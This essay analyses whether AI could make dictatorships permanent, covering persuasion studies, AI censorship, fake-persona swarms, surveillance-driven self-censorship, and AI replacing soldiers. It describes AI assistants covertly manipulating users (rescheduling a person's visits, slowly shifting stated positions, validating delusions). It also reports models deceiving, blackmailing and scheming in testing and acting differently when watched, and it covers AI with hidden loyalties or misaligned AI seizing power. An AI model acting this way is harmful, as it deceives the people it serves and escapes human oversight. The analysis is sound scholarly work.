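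Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI could therefore be quite good at getting a regime's supporters to act, for example by attending a rally or reporting a neighbour. Getting an opponent to do those things requires both changing their mind and pushing them to act, and these experiments give no reason to assume that the first leads to the second.

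Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the experiments can't show whether a conversation would persuade a conscript to fire on a crowd or a mother to accept her son's imprisonment. A ruler may not need anything so extreme, because he mostly needs people to stay at home. Persuading someone that a protest is pointless might be easier than making him love the government, but these studies tested only whether people could be persuaded to act.

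### What an AI could do over years

Amodei's claim goes far beyond these experiments. He writes that much more powerful models that were part of people's daily lives and could influence them for months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He adds that a leader could use them to keep people loyal under repression that would make most populations rebel. The claim combines greater intelligence, intimate knowledge of people and long exposure, and the evidence differs for each.

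The evidence gives the least support to the idea that greater intelligence would make AI much more persuasive. If the trend of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation continued, even a millionfold increase would add less than ten points. This extrapolation is crude because it largely leaves out better training methods, which have mattered more. A superhuman system might also find ways to persuade that no researcher has thought of. But AI can already supply facts faster than people can absorb them, so getting better at this would bring limited gains.

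Personalising arguments has made them only slightly more persuasive so far. But an assistant with years of someone's messages would have a different kind of information. It might detect that she doubts the government only after talking to her brother, and that she makes decisions when she is tired. It could then choose when to present an argument, which a nine-minute experiment doesn't allow. If it also managed her diary, it could quietly schedule fewer visits to her brother. The experiments tested only arguments, not changes to a person's circumstances.

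Amodei's claim is most plausible, and least tested, when people are exposed to an AI for a long time. Long exposure could make an AI more persuasive by building trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered a series of questions with either a human or an AI adviser. After the advisers had a record of being helpful, the AI's success rate in changing participants' answers rose from 74 to 90 per cent, while the human advisers' rate stayed at about 50 per cent. The samples were small, and the AI's gain was no longer statistically significant in a broader comparison. If the effect is real, an assistant could give excellent advice about tax and medicine for years, then use the trust it had earned to change a person's mind on one political question.

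Studies of daily AI use are still short and have mostly measured things other than political belief. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, more than 40 per cent of conversations were about emotional support. The experience shifted people's preferences about such support even when they hadn't chosen to get it from an AI. That shift is relevant to a ruler because a person who confides in software may confide less in friends, but it is a much smaller change than adopting an ideology.

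*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to what Amodei describes. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, then had people talk to it daily for 20 days about emotional or political subjects. The effects on people's preferences depended on how strongly the model sought a relationship and how long they had used it. Twenty days is still much shorter than the years Amodei describes, and liking a companion is different from adopting its political views.

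An AI might distort a user's beliefs or take over their judgements without anybody intending it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude and found severe potential for it in fewer than one in a thousand. In some cases the AI confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted, and in others users apparently sent personal messages exactly as the AI had written them. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and had risen over time. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others.

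In these cases the models mostly agreed with what users already felt. A propagandist has to move people toward views they don't already hold, and users may abandon an assistant that contradicts them every day. A system might avoid this by agreeing at first and then changing its position very slowly. Nobody has published a test of this approach on politics, and a proper test would be hard to run because it would mean manipulating people for years without their knowledge.

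Beliefs tied to identity would probably be the hardest to change. The British experiments mostly concerned views on policies, which people can change without losing anything. A Uyghur who gives up Islam, or a Pole who comes to favour rule by Moscow, may lose family and friends. More facts can't make up for that loss, but an AI might offer its own company, which would work best on people who were already lonely.

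A repressive ruler would also struggle to train and test a persuasive model. The method that improved Llama needed tens of thousands of conversations in which people honestly reported their views before and after. Preference falsification would corrupt those answers, so a model trained on them would learn what makes people claim to agree. The ruler could train the model on volunteers abroad, or start before his subjects feared him. But once they were afraid, surveys would show much the same support, say 95 per cent, whether or not the programme had worked.

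## Limiting what people can learn, say and organise

A ruler who can't tell whether his propaganda has persuaded people may be able to prevent protests even if it hasn't. Most people who dislike a government won't protest against it alone, so it can be enough to stop them finding out how many others feel the same way. He can do this by deleting what opponents write, controlling what AI assistants tell people, or filling the internet with fake supporters.

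### How opposition stays hidden

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran asked why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. His answer was that people misrepresent their political preferences in public, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, a person deciding which side to support publicly weighs the discomfort of pretending against how others will treat him, which depends on how many people are on each side. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences, though how much they mind varies. The model leaves out how much a person would gain from a new government, because one more supporter has almost no effect on whether the government changes.

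Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must join the opposition before that person will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that two crowds with almost identical thresholds can behave very differently. In a crowd of 100, suppose one person will riot even if nobody else does, one needs a single other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

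Kuran applies the same idea to a whole country. In one of his examples, everyone supports the government in public, and the opposition can win only if people expect more than half the population to back it. In another, the opposition has become better able to reward its supporters, and everyone will join it if people expect just over 20 per cent of the population to back it. The second government is in far greater danger, but both appear to have unanimous support. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure.

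The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because nobody can know a population's thresholds in advance. Such cascades are possible but rare, so *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations of Kuran's model to look for conditions that make them more or less likely.

Threshold models also suggest that a censor doesn't have to hide everything. Suppose 5 per cent of a city's residents would protest alone, and everyone else's thresholds range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If people can see a share v of the protesters, the protest grows until its size r, as a share of the city, satisfies:

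r = 0.05 + 0.95vr

If people can see all the protesters, the whole city joins. If censorship hides one protester in ten, the protest stops growing at 34 per cent of the city, and if it hides half, the protest stops below 10 per cent. Few real cities would be so finely balanced. People who knew that a tenth of the protesters were missing from their screens could also allow for it, so censorship works best when nobody notices it.

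### From human censors to language models

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines which online posts Chinese censors removed. The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Scathing criticism of the government didn't make a post more likely to disappear. Censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, and removed them whether they supported or criticised the state.

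According to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, censors removed a slightly smaller share of posts than usual during surges about government policy or other news. During surges about collective action, the share they removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For example, posts about the artist Ai Weiwei multiplied after his arrest on 3 April 2011, and censorship of them rose sharply, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

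This fits poorly with the simplest version of Kuran's theory, in which people should learn from visible criticism that others share their views. The censors apparently thought it safe for people to know about each other's complaints as long as they couldn't act on them together. Criticism also helps rulers learn where people are discontented. However, the study covered blogs and forums rather than short-message services such as Weibo, and it predates Xi Jinping's rule, so it is a poor guide to how much criticism China tolerates now.

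Censorship on this scale took many people. According to King and colleagues, websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors took part. Censors read most posts by hand because writers got round keyword filters with substitutes such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", a government slogan.

A language model can also recognise coded terms such as "river crab", which removes the main reason for employing so many people to read posts. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts for a model to classify and rank sensitive material in 38 categories. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that the priorities included pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. Many people share such grievances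 and might protest about them, so the list is consistent with what the censors were doing in 2011.

The dataset's exact origin is uncertain. It shows what somebody wanted a model to do, but not how well the model did it. People also still do some of this work. According to Global Voices, the wider business of monitoring public opinion online employs tens of thousands of people.

The calibration dilemma gives a ruler much less trouble in censorship than in policing, because errors matter less. A system that led to the arrest of one innocent person in a hundred would spread fear and resentment, while one that deleted one harmless post in a hundred would mostly annoy people. During a crisis, a censor can set a very low threshold for deletion, remove almost everything about it and restore the harmless posts later.

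Better models still couldn't make censorship complete. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the sheets signalled dissent without using any forbidden words. A model could quickly learn to delete photographs of people holding blank paper, but people in the street would still see the sheets.

### Assistants that leave things out

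Readers may notice when a post disappears. An AI assistant that never mentions a subject leaves them nothing to notice.

China controls its AI assistants through registration and review. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required major platforms to register any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization", and to update the registration when the system changes. Similar rules for AI-generated media and generative AI services also require identity checks, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Because major updates can trigger a security review, officials can examine a system's settings as well as its output.

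A 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, requires companies to keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. Companies must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. Because this second set covers subjects including China's political system and history, a company can't pass by building a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

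In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. The Chinese models censored more even when the questions were in English, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from training on an already censored Chinese internet.

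A fluent, polite but incomplete answer would probably serve a ruler better than a refusal, because a refusal shows the user that the subject is sensitive. Researchers also find incomplete answers harder to measure, because they first have to decide what a complete answer would contain.

Russia wants its own models to reflect "traditional values" such as patriotism and service to the Fatherland. In June 2026 a deputy chairman of Sberbank, a Russian bank, said the bank was offering countries in the Global South models adapted to "local values". Global Voices thinks Russia is unlikely to supply models to autocracies around the world, because the lawmakers who write its AI rules understand little about the technology.

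Assistants in democracies can be slanted too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Each time, a few lines of text changed what the chatbot told its users, without retraining or the cooperation of many employees. Users soon noticed, partly because they could compare Grok with its competitors, which people with only one permitted assistant couldn't do.

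Slant can also arise without such an instruction. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate political answers from 24 models, and the participants perceived a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models. The ratings measure perceived slant, so they can't establish how accurate the answers were.

A ruler worried about protests may benefit most from an AI assistant that misreports what other people think. Suppose a worker asks whether many people are angry about a factory closure. If the assistant tells her that most have accepted it, she may decide not to go to a meeting about it. This could work even on people who are hard to persuade, because it doesn't require changing their own views.

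### Invented crowds

False personas can distort the same estimate. Suppose 30 per cent of the people posting about a new law oppose it. If the government adds one invented supporter for every real person posting, opponents will appear to make up only 15 per cent, even though no posts have been deleted and no one has changed their mind. In Kuran's second example, that would push the expected opposition below the tipping point.

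The Chinese government was faking public support online well before language models could generate the posts. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts estimated that it fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. They extrapolated this national total from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office. The people writing the posts mostly avoided arguing with critics and instead praised the country or changed the subject.

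In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues describe what could replace those writers. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time. They pursue a common aim while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues worry that people will hear the same opinion from many apparently independent strangers and mistake it for a consensus. They warn about what swarms could do but don't measure the effects.

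The real campaigns that researchers have measured were not very effective. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' survey answers with the posts they could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter before the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert campaigns had used its models but didn't appear to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

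Those results are a weak guide to what a government could do at home with current models. The Russian operation competed for attention on a foreign platform, whereas a ruler who controls a platform can order it to show his personas to everyone. Both studies also looked at audiences or attitudes, but neither tested whether people had changed their estimates of how many others agreed with them, which is what matters in Kuran's model.

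Safeguards on commercial AI may do little to stop people producing propaganda. In a France 24 investigation described by Global Voices, ChatGPT readily replicated AI-generated Iranian propaganda videos featuring Lego figures. It gave the journalist only one warning that he might be reproducing propaganda, and gave no more after he said it was satire.

If false personas became common, people might stop believing strangers online. This would make the personas less convincing, but it wouldn't necessarily help the opposition, because people would doubt real opponents too. A ruler's enemies could also use false personas to invent a crowd of protesters, which might convince real people that it was safe to protest. A ruler therefore has good reason to make everyone else register accounts under their real names.

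### Silence under observation

Some people censor themselves because they think someone is watching. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect by comparing views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about the NSA. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly by about a fifth and then kept declining.

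Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects to check that the fall wasn't part of a general decline. But page views can't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism also depends on the news. The study measured what people read, not what they say, and surveillance may affect reading and speech differently.

In Penney's 2017 survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, most said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. But people may predict their own behaviour badly. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment came closer to isolating the effect of surveillance by reminding a randomly chosen group of participants that the government might monitor their online activity. She then asked participants how willing they would be to respond to a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The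 reminder tended to make participants less willing to respond if they thought most people disagreed with them, particularly if they considered the surveillance necessary. Only about 255 people took part, and their answers concerned a fictional post. If the result holds more widely, surveillance makes minority opinions look less common than they are.

*AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay by Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security, argues that AI will greatly increase self-censorship. They write that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people more cautious, and that the effects add up. AI could combine all four by recognising someone who breaks a minor rule, then immediately notifying and fining them.

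The essay's example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection. A large electronic billboard then displayed his face, name, citizen ID number and a message saying he was untrustworthy. The case shows how a system could shame someone in front of strangers, but the essay doesn't measure how much AI adds to the caution people already feel under human surveillance.

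Schneier and Penney also argue that such systems would make social progress impossible. Same-sex relationships and cannabis use gained acceptance in many places partly because a counterculture experimented with them while they were still illegal. If people no longer dared to experiment, others wouldn't see that the old rules could change. "Impossible" is too strong, because people can argue against a law without breaking it, although they would have to do so in public, where they might also expect automated monitoring.

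### The panopticon bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian think rulers are partly bluffing about how much they can monitor with AI. By describing AI as all-seeing, governments and technology firms can get people to obey far beyond the state's actual ability to monitor them. The effect is similar to that of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because the guard might be watching, however rarely he looked.

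This obedience is fragile because people are only hiding their grievances. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that once people see the system fail, their fear can quickly turn to anger. They point to the misuse of health codes in Henan and to Iran, where many women kept defying the hijab rules even after the government installed AI cameras to detect violations. They also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people may become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

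That research only weakly supports their argument, because it concerns people deciding whether to rely on an algorithm's judgement. A person can distrust a face recognition system and still fear the police who act on its matches. When cameras miss people who openly break a rule, others learn that they might get away with it. But wrongly identifying someone, as happened to the musician in St Petersburg, teaches others that even obedient people may have trouble with the police, which will anger some but may make others more careful.

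Iran is the better example because a woman who goes out with uncovered hair defies the rule in plain sight, and online censors can't hide that from people in the street. Each woman who goes unpunished makes it look safer for the next, much as each rioter encourages another in Granovetter's model of a riot. To reverse this, the government needs to punish only enough people for others to hear about it.

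Anastasopoulos and Lian advise democrats to publicise the system's failures, so that people stop overestimating it. This should work while failures are common. Better AI would bring the system's abilities closer to what people believe they are, and publicity about successful arrests would then help the ruler.

### What foreign and open-weight models undo

A government can limit what people learn from AI only if it controls which systems they use. It can block foreign services and make domestic companies submit their models for review. Open-weight models are harder to keep out, because a model small enough to run on a laptop also fits on a memory stick and can run offline.

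Chinese developers publish many such models, which lets outsiders remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that openly published models may have subtler biases, which are hard to find when the developer doesn't disclose the training data. Closed American models are often more capable, but activists who use them have to send their questions to a company's servers and may suddenly lose access.

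The same openness helps censors, who can use these models to sort posts or write messages from thousands of fake supporters without a developer cutting off their access.

A student in Beijing could use a smuggled, uncensored model to learn what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But to learn how many of her classmates would join a protest tomorrow, she would still have to ask them, in person or over networks that the government controls. Smuggled models would therefore do more to restore forbidden history than to help people organise, and in 2011 China's censors were trying hardest to stop people organising.

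## How rulers lose power and which of those routes AI could close

A dictatorship can survive widespread opposition, and even large protests, as long as enough soldiers, police and officials keep obeying it. AI could help a ruler by stopping opposition from growing, or by replacing the people who might stop obeying. How much longer this would keep the ruler in power depends on how dictatorships usually end.

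### How dictatorships have ended

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that ruled countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine who can lead and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its leader. When Islamists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced his whole circle and a new autocratic regime began.

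The median dictatorship lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, typically lasted only eight. About 13 per cent of military regimes fell each year, compared with 2 per cent of monarchies. Only 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another dictatorship, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

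*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a larger dataset to roughly rank how regimes end. It covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies. Coups by soldiers or other insiders were the most common cause. Many other regimes ended when the people in power changed the rules themselves, for instance by turning a monarchy into a republic. Wars between states ended more regimes than uprisings did, and the natural death of a leader ended the fewest.

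Uprisings have become a greater threat to autocrats since the Cold War. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of fallen autocrats ousted by revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Coups declined over the same period. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute the decline partly to changes in Western foreign policy and note that there are now far fewer military regimes. But the rise in uprisings may not last, since Djuve and colleagues found earlier peaks around 1848 and in the 1920s.

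Neither dataset has a separate category for refusal by soldiers or police. If a crowd wins because the army stands aside, researchers will probably record it as an uprising. The figures therefore can't show how often refusal decided the outcome.

### Keeping people off the streets

To prevent uprisings, AI would have to keep protests small or give people less reason to protest. Censorship and fake personas can hide how many people are ready to join, but once a crowd fills a square, everyone nearby can see its size.

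Prosperity might protect a ruler better. Djuve and colleagues found that low income was strongly related to the fall of regimes through uprisings, and that slow or negative growth made regimes of all kinds more likely to break down. An economic crisis hurts many people at once, so it can also act as a signal to protest together. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, and a ruler who shared some of that wealth could probably avoid much anger. But Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A ruler who didn't compensate the people displaced would face many educated young people with the same grievance and time to protest.

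### When soldiers and police refuse

Once a large crowd is in the streets, the outcome depends heavily on the army and police. In January 2011, Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia after weeks of protests, and soldiers and civilian officials who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite units didn't carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

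When a ruler needs many people to obey, any of them can refuse. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 500 officers carry it out, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 obey is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If the order needs only ten officers, the chance that all of them obey is about 90 per cent.

An army can usually tolerate a few refusals, but soldiers don't decide independently. Most may obey because they expect everyone else to, so one visible refusal can set off others, as in Granovetter's model of a riot. An army that has obeyed for decades can therefore stop obeying very quickly, and its commanders may not be able to predict it.

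### AI in place of the people who might refuse

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed the help of many people, who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a leader could have them built to obey him personally. He would then need very few people, and the rest could not stop him by withholding their labour. AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, so a government could deploy them without knowing whom they served.

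Amodei has the same concern about drone armies, which he thinks could leave too few "fingers on the button". *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that military leaders have sometimes undermined dictators by resisting orders they considered tyrannical. Autonomous weapons would weaken such resistance.

AI could make a ruler less vulnerable to soldiers refusing orders well before machines could replace his whole army. If refusals spread from the least willing soldiers to the rest, he could use machines for the tasks those soldiers are most likely to refuse, such as firing on a crowd. Human troops could guard buildings and block roads, which would trouble their consciences much less. He could also have language models search soldiers' messages for signs of mutiny.

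### Hardware and the people who maintain it

Machines that use force are much more expensive than software that reads what people say. Suppose a ruler wanted a drone in the air for each of 100 million people at all times, as in Amodei's picture of drones that follow every citizen. If a drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour and a half, the ruler needs four per person, or 400 million. If each costs $1,000 and lasts two years, the fleet would cost $200 billion a year. That is more than 2,500 times the $78 million estimated earlier for having a small model read everything the same people say.

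If each technician could look after 1,000 drones, the ruler would also need 400,000 technicians. Following only 100,000 known opponents would take 400,000 drones, 400 technicians and about $200 million a year, which many governments could afford. But the ruler would first have to know who his opponents were, so the calibration dilemma would limit how he could use the drones.

Technicians and the engineers who run power stations and data centres can refuse to work, but they are in a weaker position than soldiers. A soldier ordered to shoot can see the people he would kill, while a technician who replaces a rotor may never learn what the drone did. A strike might also take effect too late, because working drones could keep flying for weeks and a crackdown can be over in days. A ruler who depended on technicians instead of soldiers would still need people to cooperate, but he would probably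 be safer.

Robots that repaired other robots could eventually make a ruler even safer. Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up robotics research and to be able to control existing machines. No government can yet put down a national uprising with machines alone, and building the factories needed to change that would take time, however good the designs were.

### Whether a ruler can trust the AI

A ruler who relies on AI instead of soldiers has to trust the AI. According to Amodei, developers have seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme during testing. Models can also behave differently in tests than in use, so a drill in which every drone obeyed wouldn't prove they would obey in a real crisis.

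A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, to seize power for itself. The plotter has to give the AI enough power to defeat everyone else, and can't easily use people to control it because the plan is to avoid depending on them.

This is a good reason for a ruler not to try, but it does little to protect his subjects. He might wrongly believe his AI is loyal, or accept the risk because losing power would be worse. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of ousted personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death. If the AI did turn on him, it wouldn't necessarily free anyone else.

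Copies of one model are also likely to behave alike. Human soldiers object to different orders for different reasons, so usually only some of them refuse. Identical AI systems might all obey an order or all fail. If a foreign intelligence service found a flaw in one drone, it might be able to disable them all. The ruler could reduce that risk by using models from several developers, but he would then depend on the loyalty of more developers.

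### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

Two large uprisings have tested governments that use AI surveillance. In October 2022, after nearly three years of strict Covid controls in China, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The White Paper protests followed in several cities in November. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the surveillance system was designed to identify individuals and had difficulty containing a mass response.

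The government gave way on policy but kept power. It lifted controls, detained some of the protesters, told people that the virus had weakened, and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. The protests were only one reason for the change, since the controls were already straining the economy and the administration.

China's protests aren't evidence of whether police would have refused to use mass violence, because the government backed down without ordering it. They do show that a ruler with extensive surveillance may still have to make concessions. Concessions were possible in this case because many of the protesters wanted an end to lockdowns, but a ruler has much less to offer protesters who want him out of power.

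Iran's government brought in AI cameras after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, but the cameras did not stop women from defying the hijab rules. Then in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the largest protests since 1979. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", but the toll is disputed and that figure is unverified.

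The cameras didn't prevent the uprising, but this is weak evidence about what AI could do, because the government had installed them to enforce a dress code. A system that read private messages for signs of a planned protest might have done better. The crackdown is stronger evidence that soldiers' consciences can't be relied on to stop a massacre. The regime didn't need autonomous weapons to survive, because enough armed people were willing to kill protesters.

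Anastasopoulos and Lian don't say why the government used the foreign militias, but fighters from abroad have fewer ties to a local crowd and may be less likely to refuse orders. Rulers have long looked for forces like that, and autonomous weapons would give them another, with no ties to the crowd.

### Splits within the ruling group

Coups have ended more regimes than uprisings have, and AI may be better at detecting plots among insiders than at finding opponents in a whole population. Suppose 20 of a ruler's 1,000 senior officials are plotting against him. A test that is right about 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else would flag about 20 plotters and 10 innocent officials, few enough for investigators to look into easily. Two-thirds of the flags would be correct, compared with 1 per cent if the same test were used to find 100 opponents in a city of a million.

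Senior officials are also harder to watch because they know more than ordinary people about what the system records, and one of them probably runs it. Geddes and colleagues judge a dictator's power over his fellow officers partly by who controls the security apparatus. A security chief whose AI reads everyone's messages, including the ruler's, would be a dangerous rival. The ruler could run the system himself, but he would still need engineers he trusted.

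Surveillance can't stop a ruling group from deciding to give up power. Military dictatorships have more often ended through elections or rule changes than by force. AI could make such endings rarer, because officers who can easily stay in power have less reason to negotiate.

Rulers would still have one good reason to negotiate, which is their own safety. Geddes and colleagues found that 80 per cent of leaders of party-based dictatorships avoided exile, prison and death when democracy followed, compared with 36 per cent when another dictatorship did. A ruler who doubted that his AI would protect him for life might prefer to retire under a democracy.

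### Death and succession

80,000 Hours lists the succession problem as one of three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes, along with external competition and internal resistance. Regimes sometimes become more liberal or collapse after a particularly oppressive leader dies or leaves office, because the successor lacks the same authority or has different goals. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed a few years after Gorbachev came to power.

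But a leader's death seldom ends a regime by itself. Natural death was the least common cause of regime endings in the ranking by Djuve and colleagues, and North Korea's ruling family has held power for more than 76 years. Succession more often matters because the new leader makes different choices.

Several rulers have looked for ways to live longer. Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up medical research, but 80,000 Hours also describes how a regime could continue after its ruler died. The ruler could put an AI in charge of the army, police and surveillance, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals. The AI could move to new hardware as the old machines wore out, and error-correcting software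 could keep its code from changing.

This plan would make the ruler less secure while he was alive. Many officials serve a dictator partly because they hope to succeed him or to profit from whoever does. If they learned that a machine would take over for ever, they would have a strong reason to remove him before he switched it on.

### Defeat from outside

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. AI could close this route completely only by giving one state military dominance over all the others. A ruler who only wants to keep his own country needs much less. He just has to deter invasion, which nuclear weapons already do for several governments.

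Conquest had also become rare before advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours, there have been almost no open attempts to take over large territories in the past 50 years, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a recent exception. A nuclear-armed dictatorship probably has more to fear from its own generals than from a foreign army, so better weapons would add less to its security than a loyal army would.

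### Whether a regime could last for ever

Stable totalitarianism would require a regime to survive all these threats indefinitely, which would be difficult judging by past dictatorships. Their median lifetime was 14 years, which implies a yearly risk of falling of about 4.8 per cent if the risk is the same every year. The table shows how long the median regime would last if AI removed part of that risk.

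| Share of yearly risk removed | Median lifetime |
|---|---|
| None | 14 years |
| 80% | about 70 years |
| 95% | about 290 years |
| 99% | about 1,400 years |

Real risks change over time, so these figures are rough. But they show that a regime could last several times longer and still be far from permanent. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to remove nearly 99 per cent of the risk, which would mean closing almost every route. A shorter-lived regime can still do terrible harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled for four years and killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population.

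In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, which quotes his figures, made its own estimate of the risk for roughly the next century. It put the chance that technology would make entrenchment possible at 25 per cent, the chance that someone would then try it at 25 per cent, and the chance of success at 5 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 per cent.

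Caplan was estimating the chance of a world government, while 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent would come to about 0.5 per cent per century, close to the 80,000 Hours estimate, but the agreement doesn't mean much because the two estimates cover different outcomes. Both sources also describe their numbers as very uncertain.

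The most ambitious technical claim comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Someone could accept that this would be possible and still think such a regime unlikely.

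The case for a permanent regime rests on four premises:

1. AI and robots can replace soldiers, police, officials and technicians, so that no group of people can bring down the regime by refusing to work.
2. Somebody who controls these systems wants permanent power, and nobody stops them while it is still possible.
3. No foreign power is able and willing to remove the regime.
4. After the ruler dies, the AI keeps pursuing his goals competently in conditions that he didn't foresee.

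The first depends on machines that don't exist yet, but that engineers could plausibly build. The second has plenty of historical support, at least for the part about wanting permanent power. The third looks very demanding if the regime has to conquer the world, but much less demanding if it only has to hold one well-armed country.

The fourth is the weakest. Error correction can keep an instruction unchanged, but it can't determine what the instruction means in a new situation. If a ruler tells an AI to keep his party in power, then two centuries later the AI will have to decide who counts as the party and whether a reform would preserve or destroy it. People who can correct the AI's mistakes can also use that power to change the regime, but without correction the mistakes may build up until the state stops working.

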